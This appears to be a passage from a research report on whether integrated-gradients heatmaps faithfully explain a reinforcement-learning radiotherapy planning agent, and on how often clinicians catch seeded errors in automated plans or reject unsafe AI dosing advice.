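The agent's 64 memory values form two sets of 32, one long-term and one short-term. Integrated gradients gives both sets a share of each move's probability, but a display that shows only the DVH leaves those shares out. We can gauge how much this could matter from a count by Abrar and colleagues, which covers 78 plans for each version of the agent. At every step, they worked out which of the 18 moves each source of input favoured most. The table shows how often that move was to cut the rectum's weight.

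| Training steps | Steps where the DVH most favoured the cut | Steps where long-term memory did | Steps where short-term memory did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 398 | 316 | 634 |
| 120,500 | 252 | 234 | 452 |
| 140,000 | 212 | 206 | 299 |
| 160,000 | 128 | 76 | 187 |
| 180,000 | 160 | 75 | 19 |
| 200,000 | 91 | 69 | 80 |

The columns would be equal if the three sources always agreed. In the earliest version, short-term memory must have favoured the cut most on at least 236 steps (634 minus 398) where the curves favoured something else. In the 180,000-step version, the reverse happened on at least 141 steps. On steps like these, a clinician looking at the coloured curves would see only the curves' part in the calculation, which may have been outweighed.

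The curves and the memory may disagree for good reason. The memory seems to store which structures have been over their limits, and an agent partway through fixing a hot spot may be right to carry on. The display could at least print how much of the probability came from memory. In the invented example from the last section, it was 0.20 out of 0.74. If it were 0.60, the clinician would know that the curves explained very little, though not what the heatmap had left out. Without that number, the colours could mislead, especially if the software scales them so that the largest value on the curves is always bright red.

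### A sound step that looks wrong

When the problem is in the PTV and the bladder, the agent tends to lower the rectum's weight. This looks like a mistake to a clinician because the heatmap is red over the PTV and bladder, not the rectum, and because lowering the rectum's weight seems to weaken the protection of a healthy organ.

The way the TPS calculates its penalty explains why the move can be sensible. Suppose all three overdose weights are 1 and the agent cuts the rectum's to 0.6. Dividing the whole penalty by 0.6 doesn't change which beam strengths make it smallest, so the cut is equivalent to leaving the rectum's weight at 1 and raising the weight on every other term, including the one for underdosing the PTV, to about 1.67. This is consistent with both problems easing in 76% to 80% of such steps. A clinician who overrode the move whenever it looked odd would usually stop a useful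 step.

Those percentages don't include what happened to the rectum, which the clinician would most want to know. The cut is safe if the rectum has room to spare, but a heatmap with an all-zero reference input is bad at showing whether the agent took this into account. A point at zero gets zero attribution, however much the network depends on it, because it doesn't differ from the reference. A well-spared rectum has values at or near zero at high doses, so the heatmap leaves them pale even though they make the cut safe. An uncoloured rectum therefore doesn't mean that the agent ignored it.

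If clinicians treated any mismatch between the red organ and the organ that benefits as an alarm, they would also get many false alarms. Even the best versions of the agent would often set it off, since the average similarity between their attributions and dose improvements is about 0.5. In an invented example where 5% of steps are unreasonable, and a mismatch appears on 90% of those and 40% of the sound ones, 1,000 steps would produce 45 real alarms and 380 false ones, so only about one alarm in ten would be real. A match isn't strong evidence that a step is sound either, because each comparison involves just three numbers per side, and two sets of three numbers pointing in random directions have a similarity of 0.5 or more a quarter of the time.

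### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model did, and plausible if it looks right to a person. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, makes this distinction by contrasting what the model does with what a human would do given the same input. A clinician looking at the screen can judge only plausibility. For example, a red tail on an overdosed rectum's curve is plausible because a human planner would look there. It might still be unfaithful if the agent lowers the rectum threshold early in almost every plan and the colour is there because the curve is high at that point. A strange heatmap can also be faithful, and this is the most valuable kind because it could reveal a real flaw.

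Some checks that sound like tests of faithfulness aren't very demanding. One is whether the attributions add up to the change in the output, but according to the survey, methods with the completeness property, such as integrated gradients, pass it automatically. In the two-input example from the last section, both ways of dividing 0.30 passed. The similarity of 0.5 doesn't measure faithfulness either, because it compares the colours with what the moves achieved. A program that painted every overdosed structure red without using the agent might score quite well on it.

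A stricter test is to remove the inputs with the strongest attributions and see how much the output changes. For the planner, the software could replace the red part of the rectum curve with values from a spared rectum and run the agent again. If the probability of "lower the rectum threshold" stays at 0.80, the red part had little effect on that choice. The agent has only about 20,000 adjustable numbers, very few for a neural network, so rerunning it many times per step would take very little computing time.

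The replacement values need to be chosen with care, because a DVH curve always starts at 100% and never rises. Changing a few points at random can produce a curve that no patient could have, and the agent's response to it may reveal little about its normal behaviour. Integrated gradients has the same problem, because halfway along its path from the all-zero reference to the actual plan, every curve starts at 50%. Curves from a different plan for the same patient would be a fairer replacement.

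### What tests of attribution methods have found

The best-known test is from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018). A saliency map is another name for this kind of heatmap. If a heatmap reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. To test this, the researchers replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting from the output end, and redrew the heatmaps after each step. Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same picture throughout, which makes them unsuitable for finding faults in a model.

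In an integrated gradients heatmap for a photo of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network's layers. But the signs of the attributions, which show whether each input counted for or against the answer, lost all correlation with the originals almost immediately. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. The integrated gradients maps still followed the shapes of the digits, and the researchers warned that an analyst could mistake them for legitimate ones.

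The shape survives because the method multiplies by the input, so the input's own pattern shows through. DVH curves are close to 100% at low doses and close to zero at high doses for every patient, so part of a planning heatmap would look the same for any agent. The display should therefore show the sign of each attribution as well as its strength. In Abrar and colleagues' example plan, the rectum curve was neutral for the untrained agent and red after training. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is an informal version of the randomisation check on one plan.

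*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the results of sanity checks depend on the images and the task. Even Guided Backpropagation passed on artificial pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. According to the paper, the correct heatmap is generally unknown.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) studied agents that play Atari games and, like the prostate planner, were trained by reinforcement learning. They collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers that had used heatmaps as evidence. Only three of the claims were backed by any further experiment. So they ran some experiments themselves, changing the game and checking whether the heatmap changed as the claim predicted.

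In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, heatmaps highlight the area around a gap in the wall, and people had concluded that the agent aims for such tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall, the highlighted area didn't follow the tunnel to its new position. In Amidar, a maze game, the agent's heatmap highlighted the on-screen score. Changing the score made the agent play worse in some conditions but hardly changed the heatmaps, so nearly the same heatmap could accompany good or bad play. The researchers concluded that heatmaps are useful for generating hypotheses about an agent, which then need testing.

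Their criticism applies to the planner with two adjustments. The planner's inputs are already meaningful, so nobody has to guess which pixels make up a tunnel. But the planner has a memory, and the researchers note that their approach would work poorly for repeated changes to agents with memory. Altering the curves at several steps in a row would also alter the memory, making it hard to tell which of the two had changed the decision.

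Explanations are still hard to verify. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) argue in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that an explanation of a complex network can't be verified while the network's inner workings are unknown. They rebuilt the Atari 2600 console in software so that gradient-based methods can be applied to a complicated system whose every step is known. They have shown that this is feasible but have not yet ranked the methods. In removal tests, the method that ranks as most faithful depends heavily on what the tester substitutes for the removed inputs, as *Back to the Baseline* (2025) demonstrates.

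The evaluation closest to the planner's set-up is about jet engines. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, trained networks to predict from sensor readings how many cycles an engine has left before it fails. They applied integrated gradients with an all-zero reference to one of these networks, an LSTM, which is the type of network with memory that the prostate agent uses. Blanking out the 20% of readings with the strongest attributions moved the prediction by about 36 cycles, compared with 13 for a method based on attention weights that they applied to a different network. Integrated gradients was therefore finding readings that mattered. However, an all-zero reference made more sense here than in the planner, because the researchers had rescaled the sensor readings so that zero was the average.

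Nguyen and colleagues also added slight noise to the readings, and the heatmaps from all the methods barely changed, with a rank correlation of about 0.98. Even the attention heatmaps, which had done badly on the removal test, were stable, so stability under noise seems to be weak evidence of faithfulness. When they trained a second LSTM that differed only in its random starting point, the correlation between the two networks' integrated gradients maps was 0.63. Perhaps the networks used the sensors differently, in which case both sets of heatmaps could be faithful. Either way, a clinician who was used to one agent's heatmaps might have to relearn how to read them after the agent was retrained. Abrar and colleagues' six versions all come from a single training run, so they can't show how large this effect would be for planning.

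The colours may also be wrong about whether an input pushed the result up or down, which is the part of a heatmap that a clinician would rely on most. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions with the effects of artificially strengthening internal features of a language model. Across 116 features, integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with how much each feature mattered, but did no better than chance at identifying whether it pushed the result up or down. A language model's internal features are very different from a DVH curve, so the numbers may not carry over.

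A future interface would probably use a language model to put the heatmap into words, which could make it more misleading. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) had language models explain agents that play a survival game. They tested each explanation by using it to predict what the agent would do in altered situations, then checking the predictions against what it did. Explanations from the language model alone scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, but only 14% of the predictions based on them were right. The researchers then had the system break each explanation into separate claims, test the doubtful ones by editing the game state, and drop those that failed. Accuracy rose to 46%, far higher than with any of the alternatives.

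### What the shifted reference inputs show

Abrar and colleagues checked robustness only to changes in the reference input. The similarities of at least 97.4% and 87.8% after the two small shifts are somewhat reassuring, since the heatmaps would be worthless if such small changes had drastically altered the pattern of colours.

The comparison was limited, though. The researchers used only the 160,000-step version and kept the PTV reference at zero, because higher values would have broken the scoring criteria. They compared heatmaps only for the agent's top-ranked move at each step. Just six of the 18 moves ever ranked first, and one of them did so only four times. Heatmaps for lower-ranked moves, which would be needed to explain why the agent didn't choose them, remain untested.

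A similarity of 87.8% is not all that close either. If each heatmap is treated as an arrow with one coordinate per DVH point, the angle between the two arrows is about 29 degrees, compared with 13 degrees for the smaller shift, so doubling the shift roughly doubled the angle. Cosine similarity also ignores the overall strength of the colours, which matters because the agent's probabilities for the reference input changed substantially. In the invented example where the attributions add up to 0.74, the move has a probability of 0.06 for the reference. If a shifted reference raised that to 0.50, the total would fall to 0.30. The two heatmaps could then have a similarity of 100% even though one attributes most of the decision to the plan and the other only a minor part.

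Finally, like the noise test on the jet engines, the check doesn't measure faithfulness, because a heatmap can be wrong in the same way each time.

### What a careful reader may infer

Suppose the agent proposes lowering the rectum threshold, and the high-dose end of a failing rectum curve is red. The clinician can infer that this part of the curve probably made the move more likely, compared with a plan that delivers no dose. A working agent should respond to a failing curve this way. The heatmap doesn't show whether the move will help, but the clinician can find out by letting the TPS run it and looking at the new curves.

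Red in an unexpected place is worth investigating. The agent may be taking a sensible shortcut, such as cutting the rectum's weight, or the heatmap may be unfaithful, or the agent may really be reacting to the wrong thing. Checking whether the named organ has room to spare will often show whether the move is a sensible shortcut. The software could help tell the other two apart by changing the red part of the curve and showing whether the agent still makes the same proposal.

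A heatmap with nothing odd in it is the hardest to read correctly, because clinicians tend to relax when they see one. It looks the same whether the agent has everything right or has worked perfectly from a 3 mm margin or limits that don't suit the patient.

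## How often do reviewers catch errors in automatically generated radiotherapy plans?

A 3 mm margin that the heatmap doesn't reveal does little harm if someone else in the clinic notices it. To find out how often that happens, researchers deliberately put mistakes, called seeded errors, into test plans and count how many the reviewers find. Unlike with real errors, the researchers know in advance what the mistakes are.

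### Plans made by people

In *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018) built six mock patient charts containing 17 errors, chosen because similar ones had been frequent or severe in incident reports. Eight physicists reviewed the charts as they would before a real treatment. They faced an error 113 times in total and caught it 67% of the time.

Detection rates varied widely by type of error. When the planned dose differed from the prescription, 92% of the reviewers noticed. Only 38% noticed when the planning system had the wrong isocentre, the point in the body around which the machine turns. Nobody noticed that one plan used the wrong CT scan, although so few physicists faced this error that the true detection rate could be as high as 39%. The wrong scan is harder to spot because it looks like any other scan, whereas a wrong dose appears as a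 mismatch between two numbers.

Reviewers may catch fewer errors in real clinics than in mock charts. In *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016) examined three years of potentially serious near misses at one institution. They judged that the physicist's review could have caught 180 of the 356 that arose before it. Of those 180, 125 reached the review, and physicists caught 47 of them (38%). Physicists reviewing mock charts were presumably more alert than usual, which would explain part of the difference. Incident logs also omit errors that nobody noticed, and perhaps some that a physicist fixed on the spot without filing a report.

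Two higher figures that often appear in this literature come from *Quality Control Quantification (QCQ)* (Ford, Terezakis and colleagues, 2012), which covers 4,407 incidents logged at two academic clinics. For the 292 most serious incidents and a sample of minor ones, Ford and colleagues judged which of 15 common checks could have detected the problem. The physicist's review could have detected 63%, no other single check could have detected half, and seven checks together could have detected 97%. These figures are hindsight judgements of what a check could have caught if the reviewer had done it well, though later papers sometimes quote them as the share of errors that the checks caught.

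On average, four different checks could have detected each serious incident. If each check had an independent 38% chance of catching the error, about 15% of such errors would still reach the patient. But the checks aren't fully independent, because the physicist, the oncologist and the therapist all see the same reassuring dose curve when a margin is wrong.

*Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool* (Semeniuk and Wroe, 2026) describes a program that compares more than fifty settings in the plan with the clinic's treatment records. The program found errors in 37% of 159 plans that physicists had already checked by hand and approved, and in 49% of a separate batch of 463 plans that no physicist had yet reviewed. Most of the errors were minor, such as a type of daily imaging that the doctor hadn't prescribed. The physicists had been good at catching severe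 errors, such as a wrong dose or number of sessions, but they missed some gaps in the outlines and some wrong instructions for positioning the patient.

### Automatic plans, with and without a checklist

A team at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston is building an automated planner, the Radiation Planning Assistant (RPA), for clinics in low- and middle-income countries. The team has run three studies of the RPA with deliberately inserted errors. A user uploads the CT scan and enters the prescription in a form, and the software outlines the organs and creates the plan. The reviewer gets the finished plan and a written report, and does not approve any intermediate adjustments.

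In *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022), eight physicists each reviewed ten automatic plans, five of them faulty. For example, one plan treated the wrong side of the body, and another had its dose scaled too high or too low. Using their normal routine, the physicists found 27 of the 40 errors (68%), almost the same share as in the mock charts made by people. Two weeks later, they reviewed ten new plans with a 90-item checklist and found 35 errors.

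Four in five of the physicists who gave feedback said the checklist was too long, so the researchers cut it to 18 items aimed at faults typical of the RPA. They then tested it on 14 physics residents, who each reviewed ten plans with or without the checklist.

| Reviewers and errors | Found without a checklist | Found with a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists, all errors | 27 of 40 (68%) | 35 of 40 (88%) |
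| Physicists, dose scaled wrongly | 25% | 75% |
| Physicists, target not matching the prescription | 50% | 100% |
| Residents, all errors | 21 of 40 (53%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Residents, target not matching the prescription | 0% | 17% |

The physicists' improvement may be partly a practice effect, as Nealon and colleagues acknowledge. The same people did both rounds, always without the checklist first, so by the second round they had practised checking an RPA report. The residents' comparison avoids this problem because each resident worked under only one condition. Their gain was similar in size but less certain (p = 0.08). The researchers assigned residents to the groups at random, but some in the checklist group dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more conscientious, which could explain part of the gain.

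The wrongly scaled dose is the seeded error closest to an unreasonable planning decision, and only a quarter of the physicists without the checklist caught it. Both groups were best at finding a misplaced reference point and a wrong isocentre, two errors somewhat specific to the RPA. Nealon and colleagues attribute this to the planner's written report, which shows both clearly. This is mildly encouraging for interfaces that show reviewers the right information.

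The researchers supplied training videos that explained which errors could occur and how to spot them, but only 60% of the physicists and 29% of the residents went through all the material. A heatmap would probably need more explanation than a plan report.

### Checking what goes into the planner

The reviewers in the checklist study knew they were checking plans for errors. In the next experiment, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, told participants only that they were evaluating how easy the software was to use. This setup is closer to an ordinary working day. Each participant did one approval task over a video call and voiced any concerns, which a team member recorded.

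Four oncology residents compared ten request forms with the patients' prescriptions. All four spotted a wrong dose, but two missed a wrong choice of lymph nodes in a head-and-neck case, so they caught 75% of the errors. They complained that the form listed the nodes too densely. The team rearranged the list by side of the neck, and five new residents then caught every error.

Five radiation therapists checked 15 CT scans each, looking for problems such as an image that cut off part of the patient. Four of them caught all three errors. The fifth pointed out every error aloud and clearly understood the danger, but was distracted by something in the room and approved all the scans anyway. Counting that therapist as having caught one error in three, the average is 87%, although the paper's abstract gives 83%. This case is worrying for a display that relies on a human to step in, because the therapist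 noticed the errors but didn't stop them.

The physicists did worst. They had to upload the final outlines, match each one to the right organ name and approve them for planning. The researchers had deleted ten slices from the outline of a cervical cancer target, leaving gaps that anyone could see by scrolling through the images. (The results section calls these "missing CT slices", but the scan was complete.) The first physicist caught one of two errors before the team found a software bug that hid the warning about edited outlines. After they fixed it and started again, every physicist missed the gaps.

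Several reviewers explained that outlining wasn't part of their job and that they didn't feel comfortable questioning the software or the doctors' judgement. They saw the screen as a step to click through to get to a plan, and they disliked reviewing outlines in a long PDF. Even so, they rated their confidence in using the software at 4 out of 5 on average, and the therapist who approved the faulty scans gave a 5.

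### Wrong margins

*Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, September 2026) is the most direct test of the 3 mm problem. Five physicists reviewed 20 prostate plans from an RPA prototype, in two batches of ten. The clinic's written rules called for 60 gray to the prostate and a 6 mm margin, reduced to 4 mm at the back, where the rectum lies. Four plans used a 3 mm margin all round and two prescribed 66 gray, with one plan having both faults. The physicists had the written rules but not the form where the user had entered the values, because the researchers assumed a busy reviewer might not open it.

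The physicists were fairly good at spotting wrong prescriptions. Four of the five caught the one in the first batch, three of the five did so in the second, and nobody questioned a correct one. The abstract gives a detection rate of 80%, which fits the first batch alone. Going by the paper's list of cases, which has one wrong prescription in each batch, the combined figure is 7 out of 10. (The text of the results counts two in the second batch.)

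This version of the error was also easier to catch, because 66 gray stands out when the rule is 60. Kisling, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, worried about the reverse, in which a doctor wants an unusual dose for one patient but the form keeps the default. The plan then looks typical, so a reviewer who checks it against the usual values finds nothing wrong.

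Margins were much harder to judge. Two of the five physicists never commented on a margin and so missed all four wrong ones. The other three caught all four, a sensitivity (the share of faulty plans flagged) of 100%. But they also wrongly flagged 14, 11 and 6 of the 16 plans with correct margins, so their specificity (the share of sound plans passed) was 13%, 31% and 63%.

Perfect sensitivity means little when a reviewer flags nearly every plan. The physicist with 13% specificity flagged 18 of the 20 plans, and a random choice of 18 would include all four with wrong margins nearly two times in three. The physicist with 63% specificity flagged ten, and a random choice of ten would include all four only about one time in 23. So at least one reviewer could probably tell wrong margins from correct ones, though not well.

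Margin errors are hard to catch partly because margins are hard to measure. Two of the physicists measured them by hand with an on-screen ruler, which is awkward when a margin wraps around a small, irregular organ. A third redrew the margin in the clinic's planning system and compared the two shapes. But the RPA uses different software to expand an outline, and Court and colleagues suggest that two systems can reasonably differ by a little under 1 mm. A 3 mm margin at the back of the prostate, where 4 mm is correct, therefore looks almost the same as a harmless difference between programs.

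The figures that reviewers normally rely on looked fine. The plans delivered the required minimum dose to 98% of each PTV that the planner had been given. Court and colleagues then calculated the same measure on the PTVs that the rules required.

| Target | Required dose (gray) | Median on the PTV used for planning | Median on the correct PTV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 57.0 | 59.0 | 56.2 |
| Seminal vesicles | 44.65 | 46.2 | 43.6 |
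| Pelvic lymph nodes | 44.65 | 44.9 | 41.8 |

All three targets pass in the third column and fail in the fourth, but reviewers see only the third column, whether or not they have a heatmap.

The researchers tried two ways of making the error visible. One, used in the second batch, was to add "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" to the name of every PTV. The two physicists who had ignored margins still didn't mention them, even in plans labelled non-standard. Two of the other three passed more sound plans (six out of eight instead of four, and four instead of one), while the third stayed at one. The change could be due to chance, given so few plans, or to practice, and Court and colleagues concluded that the labels hadn't helped. The reviewers apparently paid little attention to the names, perhaps because they didn't expect to find margins there.

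Finally, the physicists reviewed the first ten plans again, this time with an outline drawn 5 mm outside the target as a visual guide. Specificity didn't improve. One physicist who had previously ignored margins started flagging them, but only after someone had mentioned that margins were the issue.

The study is small, with five reviewers from one hospital and only four wrong margins. Court and colleagues argue that more testing is unlikely to change a negative result. That seems right for the claim that physicists can't be relied on to catch wrong margins, since two of the five didn't check margins at all. The specificity figures are much less certain. Reviewers at a clinic that plans and checks in the same system might do considerably better.

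### What false alarms would cost

In the experiment, one plan in five had a wrong margin. The share would be far lower in a clinic, so a larger proportion of flags would be false alarms. Assume that 1% of plans have a wrong margin, or 10 in every 1,000. A reviewer with 100% sensitivity and 63% specificity would flag all 10, but would also flag 37% of the 990 sound plans, or about 366 false alarms.

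| Reviewer | Wrong margins caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never checks margins | 0 of 10 | 0 | no flags |
| Specificity 63% | 10 of 10 | 366 | 1 in 38 |
| Specificity 31% | 10 of 10 | 683 | 1 in 69 |
| Specificity 13% | 10 of 10 | 861 | 1 in 87 |

If each flag takes ten minutes to settle, the best of these reviewers creates about 61 hours of extra work per 1,000 plans. For even half of the flags to be real, the reviewer would have to pass 99% of the sound plans. Reviewers whose flags are wrong 37 times out of 38 would probably start passing plans they had doubts about, and would then miss some real errors.

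The assumed rate of 1% may be too high. The introduction to *Validation of a Novel Data-Driven Algorithm to Detect Atypical Prescriptions* (2025) cites one study that found 12 prescription errors in 5,635 treatments (0.2%) and another that found 7 in 1,262 courses (0.6%). Margin errors may be more or less common than prescription errors. At a rate of 0.2%, the reviewer in the second row would raise 369 false alarms and catch two wrong margins.

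Because errors are rare, reviewers also find it hard to stay in practice. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM, 2024) recommends training with simulated errors, partly because a physicist may check several plans before meeting a significant problem. For the RPA, Court and colleagues rely more on preventing the error, and are adding default margins and a warning for users who change them.

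### What is left to the oncologist

Court and colleagues told the physicists to assume that a doctor had already reviewed each plan. Doctors normally do review plans before physicists, but this assumption may have made the physicists less inclined to question the target. No oncologists took part in the margin experiment.

Kisling and colleagues scored each possible failure in planning with the RPA out of ten for how likely it was, how severe, and how likely to go undetected, then multiplied the three scores. A missing or incomplete review of the plan by the doctor scored 3 for likelihood and 10 for each of the others, giving 300. The team's extra safety checks for the planner lowered the scores of many other failures but left this one at 300, the second highest.

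Oncologists also check one another's plans at weekly meetings called chart rounds. Talcott, Lincoln and colleagues (2020), in *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, added plans with simulated errors to these meetings without telling the doctors which ones they were. The doctors caught 55% of the plans with clinically significant problems. If their meetings were typical, they spent about 2.7 minutes on each plan, or 7 when a case needed discussion, according to averages cited in *Validation of a Novel Data-Driven Algorithm*.

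None of the three RPA studies deliberately included a poor trade-off between the target and an organ, a mistake an AI planning agent could make even with correct inputs. The closest evidence on how independently doctors judge an AI's work comes from outlining. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues studied bladder cancer treatments in which software redrew the outlines at each session. In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, they found that the accuracy of the outlines after physician supervision still depended strongly on the accuracy of the AI's version.

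## Do doctors reject unsafe AI treatment advice, and do explanations help them?

Most of the errors that researchers planted in radiotherapy plans were faults in the planner's inputs, such as a wrong margin or prescription. A clinician using the heatmap interface would instead have to judge an AI's treatment advice as it arrives. The closest experiments come from intensive care, where researchers have developed AI systems that recommend drug doses for sepsis. The best-known one learned by reinforcement learning, as the prostate agent did.

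### Extreme doses in a simulated ward

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive-care doctors each treated six patients in a simulated ward. The patients were mannequins, each with a bedside monitor, a chart and a handover note, and a researcher played the nurse. The doctor assessed each patient and prescribed hourly doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Badly wrong doses of either can be fatal. The doctor then saw an AI's recommended doses on a screen and prescribed again. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its doses automatically.

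The AI was simulated, and the researchers wrote its recommendations themselves. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, starting with a safe one to build some trust. Of the 76 unsafe recommendations, the doctors stopped about 63 (83%), let 7 stand but asked for a senior colleague's opinion, and let 6 through without asking. Counting the requests for a second opinion as catches raises the figure to 92%. The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations.

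The 92% figure is based on the assumption that the senior colleague would have noticed the problem. It probably also includes some requests unrelated to the advice, since the doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before the AI had shown them anything. Still, unsafe recommendations prompted more requests than safe ones (57% against 36%). Junior doctors, with less than five years in intensive care, asked for help much more often than senior doctors (70% against 28%). They stopped slightly fewer of the unsafe recommendations themselves, but the difference was small enough to be chance, and it disappeared when requests for help were counted.

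A doctor can also reject advice and still be influenced by it. On average, the doctors changed their own vasopressor doses by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Those who changed their doses most tended to be those who asked for a second opinion. In treatment planning, a clinician who rejects the agent's new rectum threshold might still enter a value closer to the agent's than they otherwise would have.

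For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to persuade the doctor to accept it. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, accepted the advice they had just rejected.

### Why 83% is probably too high for a clinic

Festor and colleagues defined unsafe advice as an extreme overdose or underdose, and they acknowledge that this could inflate the stopping rate. In one case, the patient had infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure, and the unsafe advice was to increase the vasopressor dramatically. A companion paper on 19 of the same doctors, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), shows how extreme these doses were. Before seeing any advice, the doctors' vasopressor doses differed from the group average by 0.04 units (the same units as above). After unsafe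 advice, their final doses were still 0.30 away from the AI's, more than seven times as far. The fluid doses were a much weaker clue that the advice was unsafe. The doctors ended up about as far from the AI's fluid dose when it was unsafe as when it was safe, and their initial fluid doses differed from one another's by more than that.

The doctors had also just written down their own doses, so they could spot an extreme recommendation by comparing two numbers. The proposed heatmap interface would not require clinicians to choose an action before seeing the agent's.

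Doctors in the companion study were not rushed and took 5.4 minutes per patient on average. At that pace, reviewing all 16 steps of the prostate case would take almost an hour and a half. Judging a planning step should be quicker, because the doctors spent part of the 5.4 minutes getting to know a new patient. But even at two minutes per step, the review would take 32 minutes, about twice as long as Gao and colleagues' agent needed to produce a whole head-and-neck plan. A clinic using an AI planner to save time would push reviewers to go faster, and they would presumably miss more.

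The researchers told the doctors that the AI had performed well on past patient records but that nobody had evaluated it on new patients as they came in. This warning probably raised the rejection rates for both unsafe advice (83%) and safe advice (29%). A hospital that had just bought a planning system would be unlikely to introduce it that way. Two of the six recommendations were also bad, which would keep most people alert.

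Two features of the experiment may have lowered the 83% figure. Intensive-care doctors usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and leave the nurse to adjust the hourly dose, so the participants were judging numbers they seldom prescribe directly. They also couldn't watch how a patient responded. A dosimetrist would be more familiar with the weights and thresholds under review, and would see new dose curves after every step. On balance, though, 83% looks more like the best that reviewers could manage with crude errors and favourable conditions than a typical rate.

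### Did the explanations help?

The screen in the simulated ward showed four explanations next to every recommendation. The first described in words how much better the recommended doses were than the alternatives, and the second gave the predicted change in the patient's risk of dying soon. The third, the closest to a heatmap, listed the five patient measurements that had counted most. The fourth showed the three past cases that had influenced the AI most.

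If explanations help doctors recognize unsafe advice, doctors should study them more when the advice is unsafe. Nagendran and colleagues tested this with eye-tracking glasses, counting fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The glasses worked for only 19 of the 38 doctors, and senior doctors were under-represented among those 19. The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. The explanations drew an average of 94 and 75, respectively.

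That is a rise of about a quarter, but it could easily be chance, as the researchers calculated afterwards that they had too few participants to detect a difference. Doctors may well look at explanations a little more when something seems wrong. But most of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself, so the explanations probably did not alert them to the problem.

The doctors didn't look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice either. They may not have needed to, because the doses were so extreme. To catch a less obvious error, they would have to compare the advice with the patient's condition.

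After the experiment, the doctors rated the explanations' usefulness 3.2 out of 4 on average. Their ratings of individual explanations were unrelated to how much they had looked at each one, so asking clinicians whether they like a heatmap display may not show how much they look at it.

An earlier study by the same group, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), measured how explanations affect what doctors prescribe. In it, 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed for 16 written cases. They had no help with some cases, and for others they saw what colleagues had prescribed, an AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with a simple chart of the measurements that had most influenced its recommendation. The AI's advice alone shifted the average fluid dose by 90 millilitres an hour from what unaided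 doctors prescribed, and the advice with the chart shifted it by 85. Vasopressor doses shifted by the same amount with or without the chart.

The chart may have made no difference because the advice alone had already persuaded every doctor who was open to persuasion. It was also a very basic explanation, and some doctors said the measurements it picked out made little physiological sense. The study can't show whether explanations help doctors reject bad advice, because the researchers didn't sort the recommendations into good and bad. It does show that adding the kind of information a heatmap contains can have no effect on decisions.

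### Wrong advice that looks reasonable

Unsafe advice can be blatant or subtle. Blatant advice is so far outside normal practice that most clinicians would reject it on sight, like the doses in the simulated ward. A dosimetrist should also easily spot the mistake if a plan breaks all four rectum limits and the agent proposes raising the rectum threshold. Subtle advice is within the normal range but wrong for the particular patient. For example, a plan can meet every standard limit and still be unsafe for a man who had pelvic radiotherapy ten years ago.

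An odd-looking step can be sound, such as lowering the rectum's optimization weight to help the PTV and the bladder. Clinicians who judge steps by how strange they look would reject some good ones and accept the subtle bad ones.

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for patients described in short written cases. Five experts had already scored 24 drugs for each patient as a best (1), fair (0.5) or poor (0) choice. The AI's wrong recommendations were close to subtle errors, because they were ordinary antidepressants that the experts had scored as poor for that patient. In one case, the AI put venlafaxine at the top of its list for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for whom guidelines favour other drugs. The other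 four drugs on the list were reasonable, and venlafaxine had a convincing predicted success rate of 70% to 80%.

With no advice, the clinicians' average score was 0.357. The table shows their scores with advice.

| Explanation shown | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| A sentence with no real content | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features of the patient's history that influenced the AI | 0.397 | 0.262 |
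| Prescribing rules that apply to this patient | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong advice lowered the clinicians' scores, most of all when the screen also highlighted features of the patient's history, the explanation most like a heatmap. In that case, scores fell by about a quarter, from 0.357 to 0.262. This was the only combination of advice and explanation significantly worse than no advice.

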